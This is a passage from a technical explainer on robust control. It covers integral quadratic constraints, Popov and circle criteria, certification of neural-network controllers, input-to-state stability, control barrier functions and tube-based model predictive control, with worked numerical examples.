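1. At every frequency, a|M|² + 2 Re(bM*) + c is below zero by at least some fixed margin.
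2. The constraint also holds for every scaled-down component τΔ, with τ anywhere from 0 to 1.
3. For each of these τ, the equations of the loop have a unique, causal solution.

The first condition makes the integral negative for any signal that has passed through M, while the constraint makes it zero or positive for any signal that has passed through Δ. So no finite-energy signal can sustain itself around the loop. But the signals in an unstable loop grow without limit, so their energy is infinite and the constraint doesn't apply to them.

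The second condition closes this gap. At τ = 0 the component is disconnected and the loop is stable. The first two conditions limit the loop's gain to the same bound for every τ. As τ rises in small steps, the loop can't become unstable, because its gain would have to pass that bound first. Such a gradual deformation is called a *homotopy*.

An example shows why the second condition is needed. Let M = 1/(s + 1) and let Δ double its input, so that p = 2z. The loop then obeys dz/dt = z and is unstable. Suppose the constraint requires z to differ from p/2 by at most 0.4 times the size of p. Δ satisfies this constraint because z = p/2. M violates it at every frequency because 1/(1 + jω) is 0.5 away from 1/2. The first condition therefore holds even though the loop is unstable. The second condition fails because the constraint excludes gains below 1.11, including the gain of 1 at which the loop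 loses stability.

Seiler, Packard and Balas note in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints* that the theorem bounds the loop's gain over every finite time, even though some of its constraints hold only over infinite time. A constraint that holds up to every finite time is called *hard*. Proofs with hard constraints can often track stored energy through time instead of using a homotopy.

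### Size, phase and sectors

Several older stability tests are special cases with particular multipliers.

| Known fact about the component | Constraint | Test on the rest of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Its gain is at most 1 | ∫ (z² − p²) dt ≥ 0 | Size of M below 1 |
| It is passive | ∫ zp dt ≥ 0 | Real part of M below 0 |
| It lies in the sector from 0 to 1 | p(z − p) ≥ 0 at every moment | Real part of M below 1 |

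The first row is the small-gain theorem. In the second row, the product zp is often a power, such as force times velocity. A *passive* component never gives back more energy than it has received. A damped spring is passive from force to velocity, whatever its stiffness. The controller u = −2 dy/dt from the small-gain section gives M = −2, so the passivity test proves that this controller works for every stiffness. The small-gain test could not prove this because it does not account for phase.

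Passivity instead places no limit on size, which makes it vulnerable to unmodeled dynamics. If the controller acts 0.01 seconds late, its force on a spring that resonates at 314 rad/s is half a cycle late and feeds the oscillation. The passivity test correctly fails for any delay, however short, because the set includes springs stiff enough for that delay to matter.

A component lies in the *sector* from α to β if its graph stays between the lines p = αz and p = βz, or equivalently if (p − αz)(βz − p) ≥ 0. The corresponding test on M is the *circle criterion*, named after the circular region that the curve of M must avoid. For the sector from 0 to 1, this region becomes a half-plane.

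The D-scaling bound on μ also fits this framework. It uses the first constraint with a scale factor for each block. If the factors are constant, the constraint holds at each moment, so the guarantee covers errors that vary arbitrarily with time. Factors that depend on frequency usually give a sharper test, but the guarantee then covers only errors that don't change with time.

### A saturating actuator

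Suppose an actuator passes commands between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips those outside that range. It drives the plant k/(s + 1)² in negative feedback, so M = −k/(s + 1)². Saturation never enlarges a signal, so its gain is 1. The plant's gain peaks at k at zero frequency, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability for every k below 1.

Saturation also never changes a signal's sign, so it lies in the sector from 0 to 1. The circle criterion requires the real part of k/(1 + jω)² to stay above −1. The real part of 1/(1 + jω)² is

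(1 − ω²)/(1 + ω²)²,

which is never less than −1/8, a value it takes at ω = √3. The criterion therefore certifies every k below 8. Using one more fact about the actuator has raised the limit eightfold.

The limit is still conservative, because the sector also contains gains that change with time. The most harmful one is 0 while the output moves away from zero and 1 while it returns, and it destabilizes the loop once k reaches about 17. A saturating actuator can't vary its gain this way, because its output depends only on its present input. Popov's criterion uses that fact, and requires the real part of (1 + jωq)k/(1 + jω)² to exceed −1 for some q ≥ 0. With q = 1/2 the real part is k/(1 + ω²)², which is always positive, so the loop is stable for every k.

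LTH's lecture slides *Absolute stability, dissipativity and IQCs* (2017) trace this question to Lur'e and Postnikov in 1944 and date Popov's solution to 1960. Between those dates, Aizerman conjectured that a loop that is stable for every constant gain in a sector is also stable for every nonlinear component in that sector, and Kalman proposed a version that restricts the component's slope. Both conjectures are false, so a test that treats a nonlinear component as an unknown constant gain can certify an unstable loop as stable.

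Popov's certificate for every k is correct for the model and wrong for any real machine. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the loop becomes unstable at k = 20.7 even for signals too small to saturate. The remedy is to treat the delay as a second awkward component with its own constraint, here the weight 0.1s from the small-gain section. Combining it with the sector constraint gives the test

1 + Re k/(1 + jω)² > 0.1ω k/(1 + ω²),

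which certifies every k below 5.9. Engineers can keep adding components in this way. Each constraint gets its own nonnegative factor, and software searches for factors that make the sum pass.

Choosing the constraints still takes judgment. For nearly the same loop, the sector gave a limit of 8, Popov's multiplier gave infinity and the delay gave 5.9, and all three calculations are correct. The test is conservative when the constraints include too few true facts about a component, and its result can be dangerous when they omit a component entirely.

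### From infinitely many frequencies to one matrix

The frequency test has to hold at infinitely many frequencies, and a grid can miss a narrow peak, as the last section showed. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma removes the need for a grid. Let x be the state of M. For a constant multiplier and under mild conditions, the test holds at every frequency exactly when there is a symmetric matrix P for which

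d(xᵀPx)/dt + (the expression in the constraint)

is negative for all x and p that are not both zero. This is a quadratic expression in x and p, so the requirement is that a single matrix containing P be negative definite. Engineers call this a *linear matrix inequality*. The problem is convex, so a solver can find a suitable P or show that none exists. A multiplier that varies with frequency adds a few states to x.

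For the saturating actuator with k = 4, the plant and its feedback can be written as

dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁, dx₂/dt = p − x₂, z = −4x₁.

One solution is V = xᵀPx = 6x₁² + 2x₂². Multiplying out confirms that

½ dV/dt + p(z − p) = −x₁² − (x₁ − x₂)² − (p + 2x₁ − x₂)².

The right-hand side is negative unless every variable is zero, and saturation makes p(z − p) at least zero, so V keeps falling until the loop comes to rest. V is a Lyapunov function, a term the next section explains. Finding the six and the two takes a solver or some patient work, but anyone can check the result by hand. KTH's *Input/Output Stability and Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2000), a course page, calls the lemma perhaps the most important single result in control theory.

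### Convergence rates of optimization algorithms

An algorithm that minimizes a function is also a feedback loop, because it evaluates the gradient at its current point and uses the result to determine the next point. The update rule is linear and known, but the gradient belongs to a function the algorithm's designer hasn't seen, so Lessard and colleagues treated the gradient as the awkward component.

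Take gradient descent in one dimension, where e is the distance from the minimum and u is the gradient. If the slope of the gradient is always between 1 and 10, the gradient lies in the sector from 1 to 10, so (u − e)(10e − u) ≥ 0. With a step size of 2/11, the next error is e − 2u/11, and

(e − 2u/11)² = (81/121) e² − (4/121)(u − e)(10e − u).

The last term can only reduce the error. Each step therefore leaves at most 9/11 of the previous error, and 35 steps reduce it a thousandfold for every function in the class.

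Analyzing more complicated algorithms requires a computer, but Lessard and colleagues report that a typical problem has a 5 × 5 matrix constraint and takes less than 10 milliseconds to solve on a laptop. The problem's size doesn't depend on how many steps the algorithm runs, whereas an earlier method by Drori and Teboulle became laborious beyond a few hundred steps. For Nesterov's accelerated method, the computed rates were slightly better than those in Nesterov's proof. Lessard and colleagues also used the test to design algorithms. By searching over an algorithm's parameters, they found methods that are almost as fast as Nesterov's and tolerate errors in the gradient better.

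Their most instructive result concerns the *heavy-ball method*, which adds momentum to gradient descent. With its usual tuning, the method always converges on quadratic functions. When the largest slope of the gradient is 25 times the smallest, the error eventually shrinks by a third at every step. For general convex functions, however, the software could not find a certificate of convergence once this ratio exceeded 18. Failing to find a certificate doesn't prove instability, so Lessard and colleagues looked for a counterexample and found a function with a ratio of 25 on which the method never reaches the minimum. Heavy-ball therefore works for every linear gradient in the sector but fails for a nonlinear one, which is the same kind of failure that refuted Aizerman's conjecture.

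### Neural-network controllers

A neural network is a chain of known matrices and simple nonlinear functions called *activations*. The common activation tanh lies in the sector from 0 to 1, just as saturation does. An engineer can therefore replace every activation in the loop with a sector constraint and solve a matrix inequality for the rest. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, a 2025 paper, uses this approach and acknowledges that the approach introduces conservatism.

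*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) compares two ways of certifying a controller with eight neurons. The controller balances an inverted pendulum whose motor is only just strong enough to hold it horizontal. Each method computes a set of starting angles and speeds from which the effect of disturbances provably stays within a required bound. The first replaces the pendulum's sine function, the motor's saturation and the neurons with quadratic constraints. The second uses α,β-CROWN, a program that divides the possible states into boxes and bounds the actual functions on each box.

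| Method | Certified area (rad × rad/s) | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic constraints | 0.16 | 2 seconds |
| Direct verification, same controller | 8.2 | 9 minutes |
| Direct verification, after further training | 12.5 | 32 minutes |

Direct verification of the same controller, with the same quadratic function as a certificate, certified an area 51 times as large as the analysis with integral quadratic constraints had. The constraints made that analysis cover every function that satisfied them, including many that only resemble a sine or a neuron's activation function, although the engineer knew which functions were in the loop.

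In a second experiment, the motor's torque could be wrong by up to 25 percent in any pattern over time. Junnarkar and colleagues still described this error with a quadratic constraint, because it has no formula for a program to check. Quadratic constraints alone certified an area of 0.80. The combined method certified 6.0, or 8.1 after 19 minutes of training and 96 minutes of verification. Using constraints only for the unmodeled dynamics seems right, because they are hard to replace there but overly conservative for components with known equations.

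Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, start from a controller that someone has already trained. They compare its loop with a trusted linear loop and bound the difference between the two outputs. The steps are as follows:

1. Choose a linear reference loop that behaves as the real one should.
2. Write equations for the difference between the two loops. The network enters them through its slope, plus a remainder for its training error.
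3. Put sector constraints on the remainder and on the plant's nonlinear parts.
4. Solve a matrix inequality for the largest possible ratio between the difference and the reference signals.

For a robot arm with a 13-neuron controller, the ratio was 0.040. For a Mars lander, the bounds were 9.9 to 19.9 percent for the three position coordinates and 1.2 to 2.4 percent for the velocities. In 100 simulated landings that started more than 8 km away in one horizontal direction and about 4 km in the other, the final errors stayed within 170 and 460 metres respectively.

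These bounds limit the energy of the difference over the whole run, but Zenati and Aouf plot them as a band that the output can never leave, which makes them look stronger than they are. A difference of 1 radian that lasts a hundredth of a second adds only 0.1 to their measure, so a brief spike could leave the band without violating the bound. Zenati and Aouf also prove a theorem about peaks, but the figures for both examples are energy bounds. Staying close to the reference doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since one of the two landings they plot fails while remaining inside the band.

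The constraints may not hold. The arm's nonlinear part, θ − sin θ, lies in the sector from 0 to 0.364 only for angles within 90 degrees of straight down. At 180 degrees its ratio to θ is 1, so a proof must also show that the arm never swings that far. Junnarkar and colleagues build such a condition into their method. For the lander, Zenati and Aouf took the sector for air drag from a plot and stated that it holds at all speeds. But drag grows with the square of speed, so it leaves any sector at a high enough speed. The solver can't detect this mistake, just as it can't detect a weight set too low.

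*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, a 2026 paper, describes a safer training routine. The engineer trains the controller in simulation, freezes it and tries to certify it. If certification fails, the engineer retrains the controller with a penalty, changes the network or starts again from a certified linear controller, and accepts only a controller that passes. The paper also warns that clipping the commands during training doesn't prove that they will stay within limits afterwards.

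### How the cost grows

With n states, the matrix P has n(n + 1)/2 unknown entries, which is 55 for ten states and about half a million for a thousand. The computation a general-purpose solver needs can grow as the sixth power of n, so doubling the number of states may multiply it by 64. If every neuron has its own constraint, each constraint also adds a row to the matrix inequality and an unknown factor.

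The lander is the largest of these neural-network loops, with six states and 120 hidden neurons. Zenati and Aouf kept the problem manageable by using the network's slope instead of a constraint for each neuron. This requires a smooth network, which excludes the widely used ReLU activation, whose graph has a corner. They also analyse the controller in continuous time, which leaves out the sampling, rounding and computing delays of a digital controller.

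## Nonlinear systems and input-to-state stability

Integral quadratic constraints suit a linear loop with a few nonlinear or uncertain components. Some plants, such as robot arms and aircraft at steep angles, are nonlinear throughout. For these, engineers usually keep the full equations and look for a function of the state that decreases over time, as V = 6x₁² + 2x₂² did for the saturating actuator.

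### Lyapunov functions

A pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still, and we can show this without solving its equation of motion. In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov generalized this argument by replacing energy with a function V, now called a *Lyapunov function*. V is zero at the rest point, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every motion of the system. A state that starts in the region where V is at most c therefore never leaves it.

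Take dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x². Then

dV/dt = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is negative whenever x lies between −1 and 1 and is not zero. Every start in that interval therefore returns to rest, and engineers call the set of such starts the *region of attraction*. Beyond 1 the cubic term wins and x grows. A stable linear system returns from everywhere, and the linear approximation of this plant at zero, dx/dt = −x, gives no hint that the true region ends at 1.

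### Stable systems that disturbances destroy

If a linear system is stable without disturbances, then bounded disturbances keep its state bounded, and disturbances that fade away leave it at rest. For nonlinear systems, as Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, points out, neither is true in general. In the system

dx/dt = −x + xw

the state decays as e^(−t) when the disturbance w is 0. When w is constantly 2, the equation becomes dx/dt = x, and the state grows as e^t. V = x² is a perfectly good Lyapunov function for the undisturbed system, but w acts on the damping itself.

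Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, gives a worse case:

dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)w.

If w = 1 and x starts at zero, x reaches infinity after 2.4 seconds. Even a disturbance that decays to zero can make x grow without bound. For example, if w = 1/√(2t + 2) and x starts at √2, the solution is x = √(2t + 2).

Real machines can behave this way too. In *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, Sontag describes a robot arm that can turn and extend. A standard controller brings the arm to any fixed target, but certain bounded motions of the target excite a "nonlinear resonance" that makes the arm's state grow without limit.

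### Input-to-state stability

Sontag's definition of 1989 rules such behaviour out. A system is *input-to-state stable*, or ISS, if for every start and every disturbance

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |w| so far).

The function β bounds the effect of the initial state. It increases with |x(0)| and decays to zero over time. The function γ is zero at zero, increases with the size of the disturbance, and bounds the state once the effect of the initial state has decayed.

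For dx/dt = −x + w the solution is

x(t) = e^(−t) x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−s)) w(s) ds.

The exponential factors in the integral add up to less than 1, so the integral can't exceed the largest |w|, and

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−t) |x(0)| + largest |w|.

If x starts at 10 and |w| never exceeds 0.5, then |x| is below 0.57 after five seconds.

In this example γ is a straight line whose slope is an ordinary gain. In general γ is a curve. For dx/dt = −x³ + w it is the cube root, and no single number describes the system's gain. A disturbance of 0.001 can hold the state at 0.1, a hundred times the size of the disturbance, while a disturbance of 1,000 can hold it only at 10.

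Sontag and Yuan Wang proved in 1995 that a system is ISS exactly when it has a function V, zero at rest and growing without limit as the state does, for which

dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|w|),

where α and σ start at zero and increase without limit. For dx/dt = −x + w, the choice V = x² gives

dV/dt = −2x² + 2xw ≤ −x² + w²,

so V falls whenever |x| is larger than |w|. No such V exists for dx/dt = −x + xw.

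They also proved that ISS is equivalent to a kind of robust stability, in which the system stays stable when w is any function of time and the current state, as long as |w| stays below some limit that grows with |x|. ISS therefore covers certain model errors as well as outside disturbances. It doesn't cover unmodeled dynamics, because the output of a lag or a vibrating structure depends on the past as well as the current state.

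ISS requires only that some γ exist. Sontag calls this point of view "topological" rather than "metric". It leads to elegant theorems, but an engineer who needs to know whether a robot arm will stay within five centimetres of its path still has to calculate γ.

### The nonlinear small-gain theorem

Unmodeled dynamics form a feedback loop with the rest of the plant, so their effect depends on how two systems interact. If one ISS system drives another and nothing feeds back, the pair is always ISS. In a feedback loop this is no longer so, as *A small gain condition for interconnections of ISS systems* (2010) notes. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, proved that the loop is ISS if

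γ₁(γ₂(s)) < s for every s > 0,

with a little slack. A signal of size s then comes back smaller after one trip round the loop. The linear theorem is the case in which both curves are straight lines with slopes g and h, and gh < 1.

Consider the loop

dx₁/dt = −x₁³ + x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + c x₁³.

The upper system has γ₁(s) = ∛s, which is very steep for small signals, and the lower has γ₂(s) = cs³, which is very steep for large ones. Neither has a finite linear gain, so the linear theorem does not apply. Composing the curves gives ∛c · s, which is less than s exactly when c is below 1. This limit is sharp, since for c = 2 the state can grow from arbitrarily small initial values.

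If the condition fails only for small signals, Jiang and colleagues still obtain the weaker guarantee that the state ends up in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium. They also use the theorem to design controllers for plants with an unmeasured part. That part has to be ISS with the measured state as its input, and the designer needs to know its gain function, which plays the role of the weight W in H-infinity design.

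### Designing for a bounded disturbance

A *control Lyapunov function* is a function V such that, at every state away from rest, some allowed input makes V decrease. It is *robust* if, at each such state, a single input makes V decrease for every disturbance within the bound. The same input must work for all of them because the controller has to choose it without knowing the disturbance. Usually V need only decrease outside a small ball around rest, since a persistent disturbance will keep the state moving slightly.

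Suppose that the plant is

dx/dt = x + (x² + 1)(u + w),

and the designer believes that the actuator disturbance w never exceeds 1 in size. On the nominal model, the controller u = −2x/(x² + 1) works well, because it cancels the nonlinearity and leaves dx/dt = −x. With the disturbance, however, the loop is Sontag's system from above, which w = 1 drives to infinity in 2.4 seconds.

*Lyapunov redesign* keeps this controller and adds a term as strong as the worst disturbance, −1 when x is positive and +1 when x is negative. With V = x²/2,

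dV/dt = −x² − (x² + 1)(|x| − xw) ≤ −x² for every |w| ≤ 1.

The added term would make a real actuator switch rapidly back and forth near zero, so designers smooth it, here by replacing it with −10x when x is between −0.1 and 0.1. The state then ends within 0.09 of zero, and the commanded input never exceeds 2.

Sontag adds the plain term −x to the same controller instead. The loop becomes

dx/dt = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)w,

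in which the cubic term eventually outgrows the quadratic one for any w, so the loop is ISS. By Sontag's 1989 theorem a redesign of this type exists for every plant that is linear in u and that smooth feedback can stabilize. The theorem requires the disturbance to enter where the input does, and it puts no limit on the input.

| Constant disturbance w | Where x settles with the redesign for \|w\| ≤ 1 | Where x settles with the added −x |
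|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 1.1 | 0.10 if x starts below 9.9, otherwise x diverges | 0.64 |
| 1.6 | x diverges from every start | 1.10 |

The controller that uses the assumed bound is six times as accurate as the other controller when the disturbance stays within that bound. If the disturbance is 60 percent larger than assumed, it can no longer control the plant at all, while the other controller's error only doubles.

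The added −x also has the drawback of requiring a large input when x is large. At x = 10, the controller requires an input of 10.2. If the actuator can supply only 2, a constant disturbance of 2 makes any positive x grow, whatever the controller does. The loss of accuracy is therefore gradual, as in the last column, only while the actuator can supply the required input.

### Control barrier functions

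Often the requirement is only that the state stay out of some region. A *control barrier function* h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and at every safe state some allowed input achieves

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for a fixed positive α. (More general versions replace αh with an increasing function of h.) Far from the edge h may fall quickly, near it only slowly, and on the edge not at all. A controller that always satisfies the condition therefore never leaves the safe set.

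Let p be a robot's distance from a line it must not cross, and let the controller command its velocity, so that dp/dt = u. With h = p and α = 1 per second, the condition is u ≥ −p. The robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 2 metres away, but only at up to 0.1 m/s from 10 centimetres. Engineers use this condition as a *safety filter*. Any controller, including an unverified neural network, outputs a velocity, and the filter changes that velocity only if it violates the condition.

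If something may push the robot towards the line at up to 0.2 m/s, the robust form of the condition is u ≥ −p + 0.2. The robot can then no longer hold a position closer than 20 centimetres to the line, even when nothing pushes it.

Limits on the input can invalidate a plausible barrier function. A car that approaches a wall at 25 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s² needs 39 metres to stop. If h is only the distance to the wall, the brakes can't satisfy the barrier condition when the car is one metre away at that speed. The safe set has to exclude every state from which the brakes can't stop the car in time, so h has to include the stopping distance.

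### Gradual and abrupt loss

If the push on the robot reaches 0.3 m/s when the filter allows for only 0.2, the condition still keeps p above −0.1, so the robot crosses the line by at most 10 centimetres. Every 0.1 m/s of error in the bound adds 10 centimetres to this maximum. Crossing by that much is a nuisance if the line is painted on the floor, but the robot falls if the line is the edge of a platform.

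The car's guarantee depends on its deceleration limit. If a wet road halves the deceleration to 4 m/s² and the filter still starts braking at 39 metres, the car hits the wall at 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h.

Many certificates give bounds that loosen gradually as the disturbance grows, up to a limit beyond which they guarantee nothing. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for systems that move in time steps, in which V shrinks by at least a fraction κ at each step, apart from an increase of at most v due to the disturbance. V then settles below v/κ. Suppose κ is 0.1 and the condition has been verified only where V is at most 1. A disturbance with v = 0.05 leaves V below 0.5 in the long run, and one with v = 0.1 leaves it below 1. At v = 0.11 the limit would be 1.1, which lies outside the verified region, so the theorem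 guarantees nothing, though the plant may still behave well.

An engineer who doubts the error bound should therefore ask how fast the guarantee weakens as disturbances exceed the bound, and how large a disturbance can get before the guarantee fails. The usual statement, that the system is safe for all disturbances up to the bound, doesn't include either number.

### Peaking and actuator lag

Fast controllers tempt designers because they leave a disturbance less time to act, but they can create large disturbances of their own. Let x₁ be a position error, x₂ its rate of change, and u = −k²x₁ − 2kx₂ the acceleration. The error disappears faster for larger k. On the way, though, if x₁ starts at 1 with no speed, x₂ dips to −0.37k, which is −0.37 for k = 1 and −37 for k = 100. Hector Sussmann and Petar Kokotović analysed this *peaking* in 1991. Suppose that the speed affects another part of the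 machine according to

dz/dt = −½(1 + x₂)z³.

With k = 1, z decays from every starting value, but with k = 100 and z starting at 2, z reaches infinity in a hundredth of a second, before the position error vanishes. The z equation is stable when x₂ is zero but not ISS with x₂ as its input, so the theorem about one system driving another doesn't apply.

Actuator lag is a more basic problem because the designer's model omits part of the state. For the plant dx/dt = x² + u, the controller u = −x² − x gives dx/dt = −x, and V = x² proves stability from every initial value of x. If the actuator follows its command with a lag of 0.1 seconds, the loop still returns to rest from x = 1. From x = 10, with the actuator initially at zero, x reaches infinity in about 0.12 seconds because the correction comes too late to cancel the x² term. The proof no longer applies because the state now includes the actuator's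 current output, and V depends only on x.

*Backstepping* handles a lag that the designer knows about. The designer treats the actuator's output as another state, works out what that output should be, and adds a term to V for the difference between the actual and desired outputs. This requires an equation for the extra state, so backstepping doesn't help with a lag that nobody has modeled.

Safety filters have the same weakness. If the robot's motor responds with a lag of τ seconds and the main controller always commands the fastest approach the filter permits, the robot crosses the safety boundary when ατ exceeds ¼. With α = 1, the robot can tolerate a lag of up to 0.25 seconds. Raising α to 5 makes the filter interfere less, but reduces the tolerable lag to 0.05 seconds.

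### Finding and checking certificates

Theorems guarantee that a stable system has a Lyapunov function but usually give no way to construct it. According to *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025), functions derived by hand are often conservative and are hard to find for plants with many states. Since about 2019 researchers have trained neural networks to serve as V or h, often together with a neural controller. Training only makes the conditions hold at the sampled states, so a separate program must then prove that they hold everywhere between the samples.

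Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, did this for plants with disturbances. One test used an inverted pendulum of 1 kg and 1 metre, with a motor limited to 15 N m. The disturbance was an unknown torque of at most 0.4 N m, made up of a 0.1 N m sine wave and friction. The certified region, which the state provably can't leave, covered 72 percent of the states considered, or 75 percent with a deeper network. LQR covered 23 percent and an earlier neural method 29 percent. In simulations from 200 starts on the edge of the region, the new controller took 9.7 seconds on average to settle, compared with 11.4 for LQR and 8.5 for the earlier neural method, and it used the least control effort of the three. The Lyapunov function V may rise within a radius of 0.3 around the upright position, so the proof guarantees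 only that the pendulum ends up near upright. In the simulations it came within 0.05.

The proof gets much harder as the number of state variables grows. Wei and colleagues divide the possible states into boxes and apply branch and bound to the rate of change of V. Proving that V falls took the following times on one graphics card, with a two-layer network for V:

| Plant | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
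| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 1.3 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 13 seconds |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours |

These are large improvements. dReal, a general-purpose solver that earlier studies relied on, had not finished the pole on a cart after four hours.

For barrier functions too, the difficulty of verification can depend far more on the plant and its safe set than on the size of the network. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, using about 9,000 regions. Their hardest case had only two layers of 64 neurons but needed 3 million regions and 36 minutes.

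Training also gets harder as states are added. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that for a pole on a cart, the final region of attraction filled less than 1 percent of the training domain, so random samples almost always fell outside it. Li, Zhong and colleagues instead chose samples on both sides of the region's estimated edge and enlarged the domain during training. Their regions were between 5 and 150,000 times as large as those of earlier methods, which suggests that much of the earlier conservatism came from the search rather than the plants.

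An engineer who doubts the plant's equations can add the missing dynamics to them before attempting such a proof. But each actuator lag adds another state, and in Wei and colleagues' tests, going from six states to eight made checking take 68 times as long.

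## Robust and tube-based model predictive control

A Lyapunov or barrier function has to work at every state the plant might visit. *Model predictive control* (MPC) instead plans only from the state the plant is in now, and does most of its computing while the plant runs. Chemical plants and oil refineries have long used it, partly because it takes limits into account directly, such as a valve that can't be more than fully open. At every time step the controller

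1. measures the state;
2. uses the nominal model to find the cheapest sequence of inputs for the next N steps, the *horizon*, that keeps all predicted states and inputs within their limits;
3. applies the first input and discards the rest;
4. measures again and makes a new plan.

The repeated measurements make this a feedback controller, but each plan still assumes that the nominal model is exact.

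### When no allowed plan exists

The car from the last section approaches a wall at 25 m/s and needs 39 metres to stop at its maximum deceleration of 8 m/s². If the horizon is only one second, the wall doesn't affect any plan until the car is 25 metres away, which is too late. A longer horizon prevents this failure, but the car can still crash if it brakes less effectively than the model predicts. The optimal plan may be to brake at the last possible moment and stop exactly at the wall, which the nominal model allows. If a wet patch then limits the deceleration to 7 m/s² for the first second, the car is left 17.6 metres from the wall at 18 m/s and needs 20.3 metres to stop, even at full deceleration. Every possible plan now hits the wall, so the optimiser has no solution to return.

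A controller is *recursively feasible* if the existence of an allowed plan now guarantees one at every later step. When the model is exact, engineers obtain this property by requiring each plan to end in a *terminal set*, where a simple backup controller can keep the plant within its limits forever. For the car, the terminal set could be the states in which it stands still in front of the wall. At the next step, the controller can always reuse the rest of the old plan and add one step of the backup. This argument assumes that the plant arrives where the plan predicted, but a disturbance pushes it somewhere else.

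The robust version needs sets that disturbances can't push the state out of. A set is *robustly control invariant* if, from every state in it, some allowed input keeps the next state in the set whatever the disturbance does. (If the controller is already fixed, the term is *robustly positively invariant*.) Let x⁺ be the state one step after x, and consider the unstable plant

x⁺ = 2x + u + w

with |u| at most 0.5. Without disturbances, the controller can hold any x up to 0.5. If |w| can reach 0.1, the limit falls to 0.4. From 0.45 the nominal model still offers a plan, which takes x to 0.4 and then to 0.3. But two disturbances of 0.1 take x to 0.5 and then to 0.6, from which no allowed input can bring it back.

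### Min-max control

*Min-max* control looks for the plan with the lowest worst-case cost and requires it to respect the limits under every allowed sequence of disturbances. Its simplest form chooses one fixed sequence of inputs for all of them. Consider a plant with

x⁺ = x + u + w, |w| ≤ 0.1, |x| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 0.5.

Under a fixed sequence of inputs the disturbances add up, so after ten steps the state may be anywhere within 1 of its predicted value. With a horizon of 11 steps no plan is allowed, although the plant is easy to control. The calculation ignores the corrections the controller will make after future measurements. The textbook by Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, *MPC book 2nd edition 3rd printing*, analyzes the same plant with |w| up to 1. Without feedback, the gap between the two most extreme trajectories grows by 2 at every step, but with an optimal feedback designed for the undisturbed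 plant it levels off at 3.24.

*Min-max feedback model predictive control for constrained linear systems* (Scokaert and Mayne, 1998) therefore includes future feedback in the optimisation. The plan becomes a tree, with different inputs for different disturbance histories. This resolves the feasibility problem but makes the calculation much larger. Even if only the two extreme disturbances matter at each step, there are 1,024 sequences over ten steps and about a million over twenty. Rawlings and colleagues estimate that process-control problems can have more than a million constraints. *Feedback min-max model predictive control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2004) describes such problems as generally too demanding for practical use.

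### A tube around the plan

Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005), in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*, used a much cheaper method. The controller plans for the nominal model alone, and a fixed feedback holds the real state near the plan. Let z and v be the planned state and input, so that z⁺ = z + v. The real input is

u = v − 0.5(x − z).

Subtracting the plan from the plant's equation gives the error e = x − z:

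e⁺ = 0.5e + w.

If |e| is at most 0.2, the next error is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is therefore robustly positively invariant, which means a real state that starts within 0.2 of the plan stays within 0.2 of it. Engineers call this band around the plan a *tube*.

The feedback corrections use up to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the input. The real plant stays within its limits if the plan stays within tighter ones, |z| ≤ 0.8 and |v| ≤ 0.4. Planning with these tighter limits is called *constraint tightening*.

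The optimisation now contains no disturbance, so it is only slightly harder to solve than ordinary MPC. Recursive feasibility is also restored, because disturbances move the real state but not the plan, so the rest of the old plan is always available. Mayne, Seron and Raković also let the optimiser choose where each new plan starts, as long as the real state lies inside the tube around that starting point. The real state is guaranteed to end up within 0.2 of its target.

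Tubes can take up a large share of the range allowed for states and inputs. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, give an example with two states, limited to 1.85 and 2, and an input limited to 2.4. A disturbance of up to 0.5 acts on each state. They chose the feedback by optimisation to keep the tube small, but it still takes up half of each state's limit and 0.88 of the input's 2.4, which leaves 1.52 for the plan.

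Some of this loss is avoidable. If the real state starts exactly on the plan, the error in the scalar example can't exceed 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three. Rawlings and colleagues therefore describe a version that tightens the constraints less on the early steps of a plan than on the later ones, so a plan exists from more states.

### When the disturbance bound is wrong

With this feedback the tube's half-width is twice the bound on w, and the corrections use an amount of input equal to the bound.

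| Assumed bound on \|w\| | Half-width of the tube | Limit on the planned \|x\| | Limit on the planned \|u\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

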